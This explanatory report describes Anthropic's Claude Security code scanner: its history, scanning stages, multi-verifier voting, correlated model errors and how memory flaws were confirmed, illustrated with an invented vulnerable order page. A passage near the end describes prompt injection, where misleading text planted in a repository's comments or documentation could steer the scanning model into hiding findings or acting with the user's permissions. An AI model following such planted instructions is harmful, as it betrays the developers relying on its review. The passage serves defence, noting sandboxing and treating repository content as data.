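# How Claude Code Security scans code and proposes patches

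## What Claude Code Security is and what it was built to fix

Claude Code Security is a tool from the AI company Anthropic that reads a program's source code, reports security flaws and proposes fixes. Anthropic released it on 20 February 2026 as a limited research preview, renamed it Claude Security in April and rebuilt it in October. It began as a feature of the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code lets the language model Claude read files, run commands and edit code at a developer's request. Developers can also use Claude Code in a terminal, code editor or desktop app.

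Anthropic's launch post, *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), describes how the February version worked. A user connected a repository, which holds a project's code and history, and asked for a scan. Claude read the code and collected suspected flaws, then tried to prove or disprove each one. The flaws it had not ruled out appeared on a dashboard with ratings for severity and for Claude's confidence that the flaw was real. The user could review a suggested fix there, and no code changed until a developer approved it.

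A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to read, change or disrupt what they should not. The late October 2026 edition of the tool's help page, Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, gives the example of a web shop customer who asks for order number 123 and gets someone else's order because the program never checks whose order it is. Security engineers call this broken access control. If a tool reports such a flaw and the check turns out to exist elsewhere in the program, the report is a false positive. Triage means deciding which reports are real, which matter and who should fix them. A patch is a change to the code that removes the vulnerability, in this case perhaps one line that compares the order's owner with the logged-in customer. Developers usually submit a patch as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before anyone merges it into the main code.

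### More flaws than people to fix them

Anthropic said it built the tool because of a shortage of people. According to the launch post, security teams have more vulnerabilities than they can handle, and finding the subtle ones that attackers favour takes skilled researchers, whose backlogs keep growing. *Getting started with Claude Security*, Anthropic's setup guide for the first public beta, adds that most engineering teams lack the time and skills to review every change for security. In *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs*, Goldman (2026) also described security teams as often overwhelmed by the amount of code they have to protect.

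Most of this comes from Anthropic, which sells the tool, but some outside evidence suggests that unfixed flaws matter more than they used to. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic automates software security reviews with Claude Code* (2025) cites Verizon's annual data breach report, in which cases of attackers getting into systems by exploiting vulnerabilities rose 34% from the previous year's report.

However, the main bottleneck may be reviewing suspected vulnerabilities rather than finding them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) describes a separate project in which the company's staff spent six months scanning important software with its latest models. They found over 29,000 suspected vulnerabilities, but people had managed to review only about 6,000, roughly a fifth, even though Anthropic has plenty of money and a direct interest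 in the result. Volunteer projects also struggle to review the reports they receive. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf*, notes that the PHP Foundation, which supports the PHP programming language, had counted more than 100 invalid or duplicate reports since July.

A scanner that only finds more flaws would therefore lengthen the queue. The second look at each result, the ratings and the drafted patches matter as much to the product as the search does because they could save reviewers time. Anthropic reported in its April announcement, *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026), that early users cared most about the time from scan to fix, and that several teams had gone from a scan to an applied patch in one sitting.

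Anthropic also built the tool because attackers can use the same models. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team (a group of about 15 researchers who test its models for dangerous abilities), told Goldman that a capability useful to both sides should give defenders "a leg up". *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, casts doubt on this, arguing that finding vulnerabilities faster helps both sides and gives neither a decisive advantage.

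### What static analysis and fuzzing catch and miss

Anthropic compares Claude Code Security with static analysis, the automated checking of source code without running it, which was used to find vulnerabilities long before language models. Most static analysis tools compare code piece by piece with a database of rules, each describing a known kind of mistake, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026). This works well for mistakes that follow a recognisable pattern, such as a password typed directly into a source file or a call to an outdated encryption routine. It works badly where nobody has written a rule, for instance because part of the program is in a rare programming language.

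The shop's order page is a harder case than a missing rule. The line that fetches order 123 is an ordinary database query, and the flaw is that the page lacks a check. Whether it needs one depends on what the shop intends. The same unchecked query would be correct on a page of public product reviews. Flaws in business logic, the program's rules about who may do what and when, raise the same difficulty. If a customer can redeem one discount code twice, every line of code may still work as written.

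Rules also produce false alarms. A rule that flags every database query containing user input will do so even when code in another file has already made the input safe. Anthropic's product page for the hosted service, *Claude Security*, lists high false positive rates among the faults of pattern matching. That criticism is fair to simple tools but somewhat unfair to better ones, which can trace data flow across several files, such as a value's path from a web request to a database query. Even these tools usually need someone to specify which inputs are dangerous, which operations are sensitive and which checks make a path safe.

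Fuzzing, by contrast, runs the program. A fuzzer feeds it huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and checks for crashes or hangs. Fuzzing is good at finding memory errors, such as a program writing past the end of the space it has reserved. These errors are common in languages like C and C++, and attackers can sometimes use them to take control of the machine. Each crash comes with the input that caused it, so a developer can reproduce the fault and has little reason to doubt the report. But a fuzzer misses bugs that produce no visible sign of failure. When the shop shows a customer a stranger's order, the page loads normally and nothing crashes. A fuzzer also can't find bugs in code that its inputs never reach.

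Claude Code Security has a language model read the code instead. Anthropic compares this to the work of a human security researcher, who would look at how the parts of a program interact and where data travels. In the web shop, the model might notice that the invoice and address pages check the owner while the order page does not. By November 2026, Anthropic listed the hosted service's targets as memory corruption, injection flaws (where an attacker's input runs as a command), ways around a login, and complex logic errors. Fuzzers and static analysers look for some of these too, but the list also includes flaws that leave no pattern and cause no crash.

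A rule-based checker returns the same answer every time, but two Claude scans of the same code can return different findings. Anthropic therefore recommends in its plugin documentation that users run Claude alongside static analysis and other checks. This is a more modest position than some of the launch coverage took. Many security failures also come from how a system is configured, what it runs on and how people use it, and CSIS points out that a tool looking only at source code cannot observe any of that.

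### From a single command to a continuous service

Anthropic released its first security feature for Claude Code on 6 August 2025, half a year before Claude Code Security. It was a command, /security-review, that developers could run in a terminal before saving a change to the shared repository. *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2025) describes it as a specialised prompt covering common problems such as injection flaws, faulty login checks and vulnerable third-party components. Anthropic also released a GitHub Action, an automated job on the code-hosting site GitHub, which reviewed every new pull request and left comments beside suspect lines. When Anthropic used the job on its own code, it flagged a new feature of an internal tool that would have let an outsider run commands on an employee's machine. The team fixed the flaw before merging.

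The February 2026 preview did more: it scanned whole codebases, checked its own results and gave teams a dashboard to work from. Anthropic said it came from more than a year of research, during which its staff used Claude Opus 4.6 to find over 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software. Shares in cybersecurity companies fell on the day of the launch. SiliconANGLE reported that CrowdStrike's fell by almost 8% and Cloudflare's by slightly more, but according to CSIS, shares rebounded in the following days.

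On 30 April 2026 Anthropic renamed the tool Claude Security and opened it as a public beta to customers on its Enterprise plan. Hundreds of organisations had tried the preview by then. The April version ran on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. Users could now scan a single folder, schedule scans, and record a reason when they dismissed a finding. A finding is a suspected vulnerability that has passed Claude's own checks. Users still had to start or schedule each scan, and the tool worked only with code on GitHub.com.

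The plugin followed in the week of 20 to 24 July (Anthropic, *Week 30 · July 20–24, 2026*, 2026). It is a separate add-on that scans code inside the user's Claude Code session.

Anthropic rebuilt the hosted service on 21 October 2026, a date Cornelißen takes from the company's announcement. Users now set up a project of up to eight repositories. Claude runs one deep scan of the project, then scans changes as they arrive, deciding how thoroughly to check each one based on its risk and complexity. In *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code*, Pogorelec (2026) also describes the addition of fix tracking and a threat model. With fix tracking, Claude checks open findings against new code and marks them fixed once a patch is in place. The threat model is a written description of how the system is deployed, who can reach it and which risks its owner accepts. Claude drafts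 it from the code and the team corrects it. If the team keeps it accurate, the threat model partly answers the objection that source code does not show how a system runs.

The earlier version ran alongside the new one for about a month, until Anthropic retired it on 23 November 2026. According to the December edition of Anthropic's help page, *Use Claude Security*, most projects were moved automatically and their findings copied. Anthropic did not copy the scan history, the links to pull requests containing fixes, the date each finding was discovered or the name of the person who dismissed it. Customers can no longer open the old version or export anything from it. The guide to the first beta had advised teams to keep exported files as a record for auditors, and teams that did not do so have lost part of that record.

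The most recent development is an integration of Claude Security with GitHub Actions, which Smith (2026) reported on 2 December in *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge*. Anthropic's documentation from the same month describes a job of this kind, included in the plugin, that scans a pull request, posts a review with suggested fixes, and can block the merge.

### The hosted version and the plugin

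Two products now share the name Claude Security. Anthropic runs the hosted version, the direct successor of the February preview, on Claude.ai. The plugin uses the same underlying technology, but the user runs it. In December 2026, they differed as follows.

| | Hosted version | Plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Where the scan runs | Anthropic's infrastructure | The user's Claude Code session or shell, or a GitHub Actions job |
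| What starts a scan | New code, after a first deep scan | A user's request, a pull request or a schedule |
| Model that scans | Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest for security work | Whichever models the user's account offers |
| Code within reach | Repositories on Git servers that Anthropic can connect to | Any folder the user can open in Claude Code |
| Where findings appear | A project page on Claude.ai | Report files in a new folder beside the code |

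The plugin and the hosted version now differ less in which code they can scan. When the plugin came out in July, Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities* recommended it for code on GitLab and Bitbucket, which the hosted version could not then read. The October rebuild of the hosted version added support for both, but a company whose network blocks incoming connections still needs the plugin.

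So does a company that requires zero data retention, under which Anthropic does not keep the customer's data after processing it, because the hosted version does not support it. The plugin runs the scan and keeps the report on the user's machine, but the model runs elsewhere. According to the plugin's setup instructions, the model provider, whether Anthropic or a cloud company such as Amazon, receives the code that Claude reads. Anthropic's advertising claim that the plugin keeps all code inside the user's environment therefore needs qualification.

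## How a scan reads a codebase

In the February 2026 preview, users chose which repository to scan and had few other decisions to make. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code scans, verifies, and patches code vulnerabilities*, Claude followed data from file to file and looked for flaws that involve several parts of a program.

Anthropic added folder-level and scheduled scans in April. In its setup guide, it then strongly recommended that users choose a folder in larger repositories, because this made the scan more likely to succeed. It suggested a weekly schedule for many teams, which gave reviewers time to finish one set of results before the next arrived. Users could also choose a branch, a parallel copy of the code where developers work on changes before merging them. A team could scan two branches at once to compare a version with tightened security against the main one. Two effort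 settings, Regular and Extended, controlled how deep the scan went. A scan took from several minutes to several hours.

On 21 August Anthropic moved hosted scans to Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable model. Few customers could use that model directly, because someone could ask it to write attacks. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is much lower when the customer receives only findings and suggested fixes. By December scans could use other models for some smaller jobs, such as listing the contents of a folder.

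Projects replaced single-repository scans in October. A project can include up to eight repositories, and users choose a branch and folders for each. Claude reads code on GitHub through an app that an owner of the customer's account installs. For GitLab, Azure DevOps or Bitbucket, the user enters the repository's web address and an access token. According to Anthropic's December help page, Claude reports flaws in repositories that are in scope, and reads those available for context only without reporting flaws in them. A team that runs a web shop might add another team's login library as context, since Claude can't judge the shop's pages without knowing what the library checks.

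Claude then drafts the threat model and runs the deep first scan, which Anthropic calls the baseline scan. The team can correct the threat model and add documents, such as a description of the system's architecture. Claude uses the threat model and any added documents to decide what to report and how to rate it.

### The stages inside a scan

Anthropic has published much more about how the plugin scans than about how the hosted version does, so the stages described here are the plugin's. The hosted version may divide the work differently.

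Before a plugin scan starts, Claude looks through the repository and offers to scan all of it or one area, such as the code that handles logins. A user who is unsure can say so, and the plugin picks a default suited to the repository's size. The scan starts only after the user confirms.

In the December 2026 version, Anthropic says several Claude agents carry out a standard scan of a whole repository. Each agent is a separate instance of the model with its own task. The agents first map the program's architecture, meaning its parts and how they connect. In a web shop, the map might cover the customer pages, login system, payment code and database. Agents then search the code for suspected vulnerabilities, called candidates. Other agents independently examine each candidate before it can enter the report.

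The July documentation listed one more stage between mapping and searching, in which the agents built a threat model to direct the search. By December, Anthropic had dropped this stage from the summary and added a separate command for drafting a threat model. However, its plugin page still describes threat modelling for every component, so the step may have become part of the mapping.

An unofficial description of plugin version 0.10.0 by gmagazine gives more detail. In that version, a script divided the repository into components and handed them out to agents. It had to assign every top-level folder for scanning or record a reason for skipping it. One agent per component then wrote a threat model. Among other things, it listed:

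- entry points, where data from outside comes in
- sinks, the sensitive operations that such data might reach, such as a database query
- trust boundaries, where a request passes from someone the system does not trust to a part that it does

With such a list, the searching agents can start from an entry point and a sink and check whether an attacker could get from one to the other. The rule about folders also helps, because a model that chooses for itself where to look might never open a folder that looks unimportant but contains a serious flaw.

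Users choose how much searching the plugin does. The December version had three general effort levels and an additional setting for scans of changes.

| Setting | What the scan does |
|---|---|
| Low | Takes a quick first look, without an architecture map when scanning a codebase |
| Medium (the default) | Runs the standard stages |
| High | Does the same as medium, with more searching of the same code |
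| High change-scan effort | Uses more agents than high to read a set of changes, and also reports older vulnerabilities |

Candidate flaws go through the same independent checks at low, medium and high effort, so there is no obvious reason for a low-effort scan to report more false flaws than a high-effort one, though it should miss more real ones.

The model can also change partway through a plugin scan. Anthropic's Fable models have safeguards that flag some security-related requests, and Claude Code normally sends a flagged request to an Opus model instead. On some cloud providers, the request can be refused, depending on the setup. Two users who choose the same effort level may therefore get scans from different models that search different amounts.

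### Searching for flaws in GhostScript and OpenSC

Anthropic research published in February 2026, shortly before the preview, shows in more detail how Claude searches. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.6 in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, with the latest versions of open-source projects. Claude had ordinary command-line tools, debuggers and fuzzers, but no special instructions for using them. The experiment showed which methods the model chose on its own, but did not test Claude Code Security itself.

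GhostScript processes PDF files and files written in PostScript, a language for describing printed pages. Claude first tried fuzzing it, then analysed the code by hand, but found nothing significant either way. It then read the commit history, the record of every saved change to the code, and found an earlier security fix. According to Cyber Security News, developers had added a bounds check to the code that handles fonts. A bounds check confirms that data fits into the memory set aside for it.

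Claude reasoned that the code must have been vulnerable before the fix. It therefore looked for other places in GhostScript that called the same function, and found a call in gdevpsfx.c that still lacked the check. To test this, Claude built a file that crashed the program when opened.

Human researchers use this method too, because developers often fix a mistake where someone reported it and overlook the same mistake elsewhere. Claude would have had less information from the current code alone, because the old fix showed what the danger was and which function to follow. By late 2026, Anthropic listed reading Git history among the hosted version's abilities. The plugin can also scan a folder without version history, but then it can't use past fixes as clues.

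The fix had not reached all users when Anthropic launched the preview. On 20 February, Malcolm (2026) pointed out on a security mailing list that GhostScript's developers had changed the source code, but that the latest release, from September 2025, did not include the change.

OpenSC, a program for working with smart cards, is a weaker example. After fuzzing and manual analysis failed here too, Claude searched for functions that programmers often misuse, such as strrchr and strcat (The Hacker News, 2026). In the programming language C, strcat adds one piece of text to the end of another without checking whether there is room. If there isn't, the program writes past the end of the reserved memory, which is called a buffer overflow. Claude found several strcat calls in a row and concluded that they could cause one. Carlini and colleagues add that existing fuzzers had rarely tested this line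 of code, because the program only reaches it when many conditions hold.

But simple rule-based tools also search for strcat. In a reply to Malcolm on the mailing list, Schwartz (2026) quoted the OpenSC developer who proposed the fix as calling strcat "a magnet to any static analysis tools". Schwartz suspected that the developers thought the change pointless and made it only to stop the reports. That is a guess based on two sentences, and Carlini and colleagues say they validated every bug before reporting it. Still, the quotation suggests that other tools would have flagged the line too. Claude could add a judgement about whether these particular calls were dangerous, but the public discussion leaves some doubt about how dangerous they were.

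Both flaws are memory errors, which the researchers focused on because crashes and memory-checking tools make them relatively easy to confirm. The two cases therefore provide little evidence of how well Claude finds flaws in a program's logic.

### Tracing an order number to the database

The web shop shows what finding a logic flaw involves. When a logged-in customer opens order 123, the browser sends the request GET /orders/123. In this invented example, two files handle it:

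```python
# pages/orders.py
@app.get("/orders/<int:order_id>")
@login_required
def show_order(order_id):
    order = find_order(order_id)
    return jsonify(order)

# database/orders.py
def find_order(order_id):
    return db.fetch_one(
        "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s", [order_id])
```

A pattern-matching tool could pass this code without a warning. A common rule flags database queries that mix user input into the text of the command, because an attacker could then add their own commands. This query keeps the order number separate from the command, and the web address accepts only whole numbers. Another rule might flag private pages that don't require a login, but this page requires one.

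Claude would instead trace the number through the program. The number comes from the web address, where a customer can type any value. The line @login_required checks that the visitor has logged in but doesn't use the number. The function show_order passes the number to find_order, in a different file, which puts it into a query that selects an order by number alone. The database therefore returns order 123 no matter who placed it, and the page sends the order to the browser. The program never compares the order's owner with the logged-in customer.

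Whether that is a flaw depends on what the shop intends, and the invoice page may offer a clue. Suppose it contains these lines:

```python
invoice = find_invoice(invoice_id)
if invoice["customer_id"] != current_user.id:
    abort(404)
```

The programmer who wrote them wanted customers to see only their own invoices, and it would be odd for the shop to protect invoices but not orders. Claude therefore has a good reason to treat the order page as a candidate. It would also need to look for a check elsewhere, such as in code that runs before every page or in a database setting that limits customers to their own rows. If one exists, the order page is safe, and the candidate should fail the later verification.

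A company could catch this flaw by writing its own rule that every query on the orders table must also filter by customer. But someone would have to know the rule was needed, and it would wrongly flag the page where staff look up any customer's order.

Tracing is harder when the code sits in several repositories. The shop's customer pages might be in one and the service that fetches orders in another. Each team might assume that the other's code checks who owns an order, and someone reading only one of the repositories could reasonably assume the same. Since October, the hosted version has been able to follow data across all the repositories in a project, so Claude can find that the check is missing from both.

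Some customers report that this kind of reading works. In a statement that Pogorelec quotes, Nathan Hunstad, director of security at the compliance software company Vanta, said Claude Security had found several logic flaws that Vanta's other tools had missed. Hunstad did not say how many there were or how serious they were.

### Scans after the first

After the baseline scan, the hosted version checks for new commits regularly but on no fixed schedule. The risk and complexity of the changes, the team's effort setting, and the time that has passed affect whether Claude scans only the changes or the whole codebase again. According to Anthropic's December help page, the project's Activity tab shows which kind of scan ran and which changes it covered.

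In the plugin, the user can scan a branch's changes, an open pull request or a single commit. These scans cover only committed changes, while a full scan also reads uncommitted edits. The agents still read the rest of the repository for context, because a small change can break something elsewhere in the code. Suppose the shop had kept its ownership check in a shared function that every page used, and a developer deleted two lines of that function. The order page's code would stay the same, but customers could open each other's orders.

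An ordinary change scan is not designed to report old flaws, such as one that had been in the order page for three years before a developer changed the colour of a button. Among the plugin's change-scan effort settings, only high adds older vulnerabilities to the report. A team that scans pull requests but has never run a full scan may therefore know very little about vulnerabilities in the rest of its code.

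Even new code can go unscanned. With the sample setup, the plugin's GitHub Actions job skips draft pull requests until the developer marks them as ready for review. It also skips pull requests from Dependabot, GitHub's automatic updater for third-party components. Anthropic tells users to review those changes themselves. The job can also scan the whole repository on a schedule.

### Why a scan can miss a flaw

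Two scans of the same code can differ because a language model's output is partly random, and that output includes decisions about which file to open next. One different choice early on can lead the agent to another part of the program. Anthropic defends the variation as a result of letting the agent adapt its analysis, which helps it catch logic flaws that fixed patterns miss. That seems reasonable, but the variation can also cause a scan to miss a flaw. In the GhostScript search, Claude succeeded only on its third approach and would have reported nothing if it had stopped after the second.

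An empty report is therefore weak evidence that the code is safe. If a second report omits an earlier finding, the flaw may still be in the code. Fix tracking in the hosted version avoids part of this problem by not counting a finding as fixed just because a new scan omits it. The plugin records the commit and effort level of each scan, which helps users tell whether the code or the settings changed between two reports. Anthropic's documentation gives no figure for how much two scans usually overlap, so a team that wants to know has to scan its own code twice.

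Scans are more likely to miss vulnerabilities in large repositories because a model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so agents have to choose what to read closely. If the order page is one file among tens of thousands, an agent may only skim it. In its spring guide to the hosted version, Anthropic advised users to scan individual modules or folders, which focuses the agent and makes results more consistent. Claude can still read files outside the chosen folder for context, so it could follow the order number from the pages folder into the database folder. For the plugin, Anthropic also suggests using high effort or running a second scan when a large repository yields fewer findings than expected.

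The drawback of a narrow scan is that users decide where to look and tend to leave out code they believe is harmless. A plugin report lists what the scan did and did not examine, so a team can at least see the gaps and cover them later.

A wrong statement in the threat model can also hide a vulnerability, as Anthropic warns plugin users. Suppose the threat model contains the sentence "Only shop staff can reach the order pages." This might have been true before the shop opened those pages to customers. A scan that relied on it could reasonably treat the missing check as intended, since staff need to see every order. The report would then omit the most important finding, and the user would get no error message.

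The threat model's risks are hard to avoid because it shapes the findings whether or not it is accurate. At Vanta, findings matched the company's priorities better after its staff added their own risk policy, which focused on what outsiders can reach. In the hosted version, Claude's draft of the threat model may misjudge how a company runs its system, and even a corrected draft goes out of date when the system changes.

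Plugin users can supply typed notes or up to ten files about their system. Even if they supply none, the scan uses information about trusted users and intended behaviour from the repository's README and SECURITY.md files. These text files introduce a project and its security policy, and developers often forget to update them. Users who draft a threat model with the plugin's own command can make sure Claude reads it by naming the file when they start a scan.

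Outdated text is usually an accident, but someone can also plant misleading text on purpose. Claude reads comments and documentation along with the code, and a language model may follow an instruction hidden in material it was only supposed to examine, which security researchers call prompt injection. In July Anthropic said that the plugin treats everything in a repository as data to review, not as instructions, but that this is no defence against a hostile repository. A scan in the user's session runs with the user's permissions and under the repository's own settings for Claude Code, so a successful manipulation could do more than hide a finding.

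In July, Anthropic advised running the whole session in a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, when scanning code from an untrusted source. By December the plugin also had a shell command that uses a sandbox by default on Linux and ignores the repository's Claude Code settings. Hosted scans run on Anthropic's infrastructure, which should protect the user's machine, but misleading text could presumably still affect what Claude reports.

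The problem is most awkward for pull requests, because they contain code that nobody has reviewed yet. Anthropic tells teams to use the GitHub Actions job only where they trust everyone who can add code to the repository. By default, the job fails for pull requests from forks, the copies of a repository that outsiders usually use to contribute to open-source projects.

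## How Claude checks its findings before reporting them

A candidate finding can be wrong for many reasons. For example, the ownership check that seems to be missing from the order page may be in another file, or only staff may be able to open the page. Claude tried to prove or disprove each candidate before an analyst saw it, a process Anthropic called "multi-stage verification" in its February 2026 launch post. Help Net Security called this an adversarial pass, meaning that the checker argues against the finding.

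Anthropic has added little about the hosted version since. In April it described a "validation pipeline" that examines each finding independently. In November it promised "adversarial verification" on its product page, and in December it wrote that Claude critically reviews its own findings. All three describe much the same idea. Anthropic has not published how many stages there are, what happens in each, or what share of candidates they reject. It also hasn't said whether the checking agent sees the searching agent's reasoning, or whether the service ever runs a customer's code to test a candidate, both of which would affect how far a customer can trust the result.

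Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026), a guide from late May, explains why the company favours a separate check. It is written for teams that build their own scanners, so the hosted version may work differently. The guide recommends that the searching agent report even unlikely suspicions and that a second agent remove the ones attackers can't exploit. When Anthropic asked searching agents to do both jobs, they threw out real vulnerabilities that a separate check would have confirmed. The guide also recommends giving the second agent only the code and the written finding or a test that triggers the flaw, because it may just agree with the first agent if it reads that agent's reasoning.

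### Three votes on each candidate in the plugin

The plugin's documentation has mentioned independent verifier agents since July. Anthropic says on its plugin page that ordinary code counts the agents' verdicts, so no model decides the result of the vote.

The developer Oleksii Nikiforov read the plugin's prompts and code and described them in July on the blog nikiforovall (2026). In that version, three verifiers examined each candidate without seeing each other's votes. One focused on whether an attacker could reach the code, another on how much harm an attack would do, and the third on defences that might already stop it. Each began by assuming the candidate was a false positive. To vote for it, a verifier had to confirm a complete path from an input the attacker controls to a dangerous operation, with no effective defence in the way, and cite a file and line for each part. A candidate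 needed two of the three votes to be kept.

The verifiers received the searching agent's claims with labels such as "severity as reported", so that they would check the claims against the code. They were not allowed to build or run the project, so a unanimous vote meant that three agents had read the code and found the case convincing without trying the attack.

This process could lose some real findings. If one verifier failed to return a vote, the program dropped the candidate even if the other two had voted to keep it. The program logged the candidate's ID, and the plugin records how thoroughly the checks ran in each scan, so a careful user could notice the problem.

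The voting rule could also let a false finding through. Suppose the shop has an ownership check in code that runs before every page. The verifier looking for defences finds it, but the other two miss it and outvote the first. To guard against this, the July version had three new verifiers check any candidate that passed by two votes to one, but only at its highest effort level. Another agent then looked for the strongest reason to reject each surviving candidate. The December version checks candidates the same way at every general effort level, so Anthropic has presumably dropped the extra round or extended it to every scan.

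The older /security-review command uses a simpler check. One agent scores each candidate, and the command drops any that score below 8. According to Nikiforov, just over half of the command's prompt is about what not to report. One rule treats UUIDs, which are long random identifiers, as impossible to guess. If the shop used UUIDs instead of order numbers like 123, the command might ignore the missing ownership check, even though a customer could still get someone else's UUID from a forwarded email.

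### What a check gains and loses

A hypothetical example shows why checking matters. Suppose a search produces 100 candidates, of which 20 are real. Its precision, the share of reported vulnerabilities that are real, is 20%. If a check keeps 90% of the real candidates and 10% of the false ones, 18 real and 8 false candidates remain, and precision rises to 18 out of 26, or 69%. The reviewer has 26 reports to read instead of 100, but the check has discarded 2 real vulnerabilities.

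A second check of the same quality would leave about 16 real candidates and 1 false one if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. The table compares this with other arrangements, using the same invented rates.

| Checks | Real candidates left | False candidates left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| One | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Two in a row, fully independent | 16 | 1 | 95% |
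| Two out of three votes, fully independent | 19 | 2 | 90% |
| Two in a row, with half their errors in common | 17 | 4 | 81% |

Two checks in a row give the highest precision but lose almost 4 of the 20 real vulnerabilities, because either check can reject a candidate. With three votes, a real candidate is rejected only if at least two verifiers get it wrong. Its chance of surviving is 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or about 97%, while a false candidate's is about 3%. On these assumptions, a vote like the plugin's loses fewer real vulnerabilities than a single check and lets fewer false candidates through.

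The report's precision also depends on the quality of the search. If only 5 of the 100 candidates were real, the single check, with the same accuracy as before, would leave about 4 or 5 real ones and 9 or 10 false ones, for a precision of 32%.

Anthropic reports that, for the teams it worked with, an adversarial verifier roughly halved the rate of findings that attackers could not exploit. That is a smaller reduction than in the invented example, where one check cuts the share of false findings from 80% to 31%. When the verifier also had to build a proof of concept, a working test that demonstrates the flaw, the false positive rate fell to nearly zero. Anthropic doesn't say how many teams this covers or how many real vulnerabilities the stricter checks rejected.

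Real findings that the check wrongly rejects are harder to measure because nobody reviews a finding that never reaches the report. They are easier to see when the plugin checks a list of findings from another scanner, a separate job that Anthropic calls Vulnerability Triage. The plugin puts the findings it rejects under the heading "Not validated", and Anthropic tells users to read that part themselves. Anthropic also warns that the check is more likely to reject a real finding if the list describes it in only a few words.

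### Why a second check may repeat the first one's mistake

The last row of the table shows what happens when two checks share errors. The second check is as good as the first and also accepts 8 of the 80 false candidates. But the first check accepted 4 of these too, so 4 false findings reach the report instead of 1. If both checks made exactly the same mistakes, adding the second would not change the report.

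Similar models are likely to make some of the same errors when they check a finding. Suppose the shop uses an unusual database library that automatically limits every query to the logged-in customer's own rows. Without this information, each new verifier may conclude that the order page is unsafe. Starting fresh prevents a verifier from being influenced by the first agent's argument, but it doesn't give the verifier any information that the first agent lacked.

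Research outside security suggests that language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. This happened substantially more often when the models were individually accurate, and when they came from the same developer. A team that wants an independent opinion on Claude's findings may therefore learn more from another company's model than from a second Claude model.

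Adding more voters may not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two kinds of AI judge graded work against written criteria and also made overlapping errors, even when the researchers switched to each vendor's higher tier.

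These figures don't carry over directly to code, because a multiple-choice question can have one tempting wrong answer, while a verifier chooses which files to open and can go wrong in many ways. A second verifier should help when the first overlooked a file, but much less when both misunderstand how the program works. Users can't easily tell from the votes which of these happened. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that shared errors that are consistent with each other produce no contradiction that would reveal them.

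In its guide, Anthropic suggests having verifiers consider different angles or run on different models. The July plugin used the first approach. Running the program gives stronger evidence because the result doesn't depend on a model's assessment of the code.

### How Anthropic confirmed memory errors in February

Memory errors suit this kind of test because they often crash the program. When one doesn't, a tool called AddressSanitizer can catch it by adding checks that stop the program when it touches memory it shouldn't. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that such tools "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". They had sent 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6 to the makers of the Firefox browser, who confirmed them all.

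The February research that produced the GhostScript and OpenSC cases relied on the same advantage. Carlini and colleagues monitored the programs in Claude's virtual machine for crashes and other memory errors. Since many crashes are harmless, Claude critiqued the results, removed duplicates and ranked the rest again. Anthropic's security researchers then validated every vulnerability in the first round and wrote the patches by hand. Outside researchers joined as the number of findings grew.

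The more than 500 vulnerabilities in the launch post had therefore passed a stricter process than the one Anthropic announced for customers. They show what Claude can find when machines and people confirm the results, but they are weak evidence of how well Claude's own review separates real flaws from false ones. Anthropic continued to use human checks after the launch. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), outside security firms or its own staff normally reproduced a flaw before reporting it to an open-source project, unless the maintainers asked for unchecked reports.

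CGIF, the third case in the February research, is the best example of Claude proving a flaw. CGIF is a library for processing GIF images, and it assumed that compressed image data would always take up less space than the original, which is almost always true. GIF compression builds a dictionary of repeated patterns and replaces each repeat with a short code. But the dictionary has a limited size, and when it fills up, the compressor adds a special marker to the data. Claude realised that this could make the compressed version larger than the original, and so too large for the memory CGIF had set aside.

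Claude then built a proof of concept that triggered the overflow. This surprised the researchers more than the discovery did, because writing it required understanding how the compression method works. A fuzzer would have struggled to produce the right sequence of operations by chance. Even tests that covered every line and branch of CGIF could have missed the flaw.

Anthropic later published the *Defending Code Reference Harness* (2026), which is example code for a similar process. Anthropic describes the code as a reference and not a product. In this example, a searching agent has to crash the program three times out of three with the same input. A second agent then repeats the crash in a fresh copy of the environment. It receives only the proof of concept from the first agent, so a persuasive but wrong explanation can't influence it.

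A flaw may be real even if Claude can't build a working test for it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues describe a memory error in the operating system FreeBSD that looked impossible to exploit, judging by the source code, because a standard protection should have stopped the attack. Only trying the attack showed that the protection didn't work in this case. A verifier that only read the code might have rejected a serious vulnerability.

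A successful test can also mislead. One team described in Anthropic's guide found that its scanning agent had downloaded an older version of a library than the company used, and had reported a vulnerability that came from the old version. Another team had working proofs of concept, but the developers dismissed about 40% of its findings because the attacks didn't fit the project's threat model.

### What a verifier must establish about the order page

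AddressSanitizer can't detect logic flaws like the one in the order page, so Carlini and colleagues say they don't have the near-perfect validation for these flaws that they have for memory errors.

A verifier for the order page would first have to confirm that an ordinary customer can open it, since another part of the system might limit the page to staff. The verifier would then retrace the order number's path to the database and confirm that nothing changes or restricts the number on the way. It would also check what the page returns, since exposing a name and home address is more serious than exposing a delivery status.

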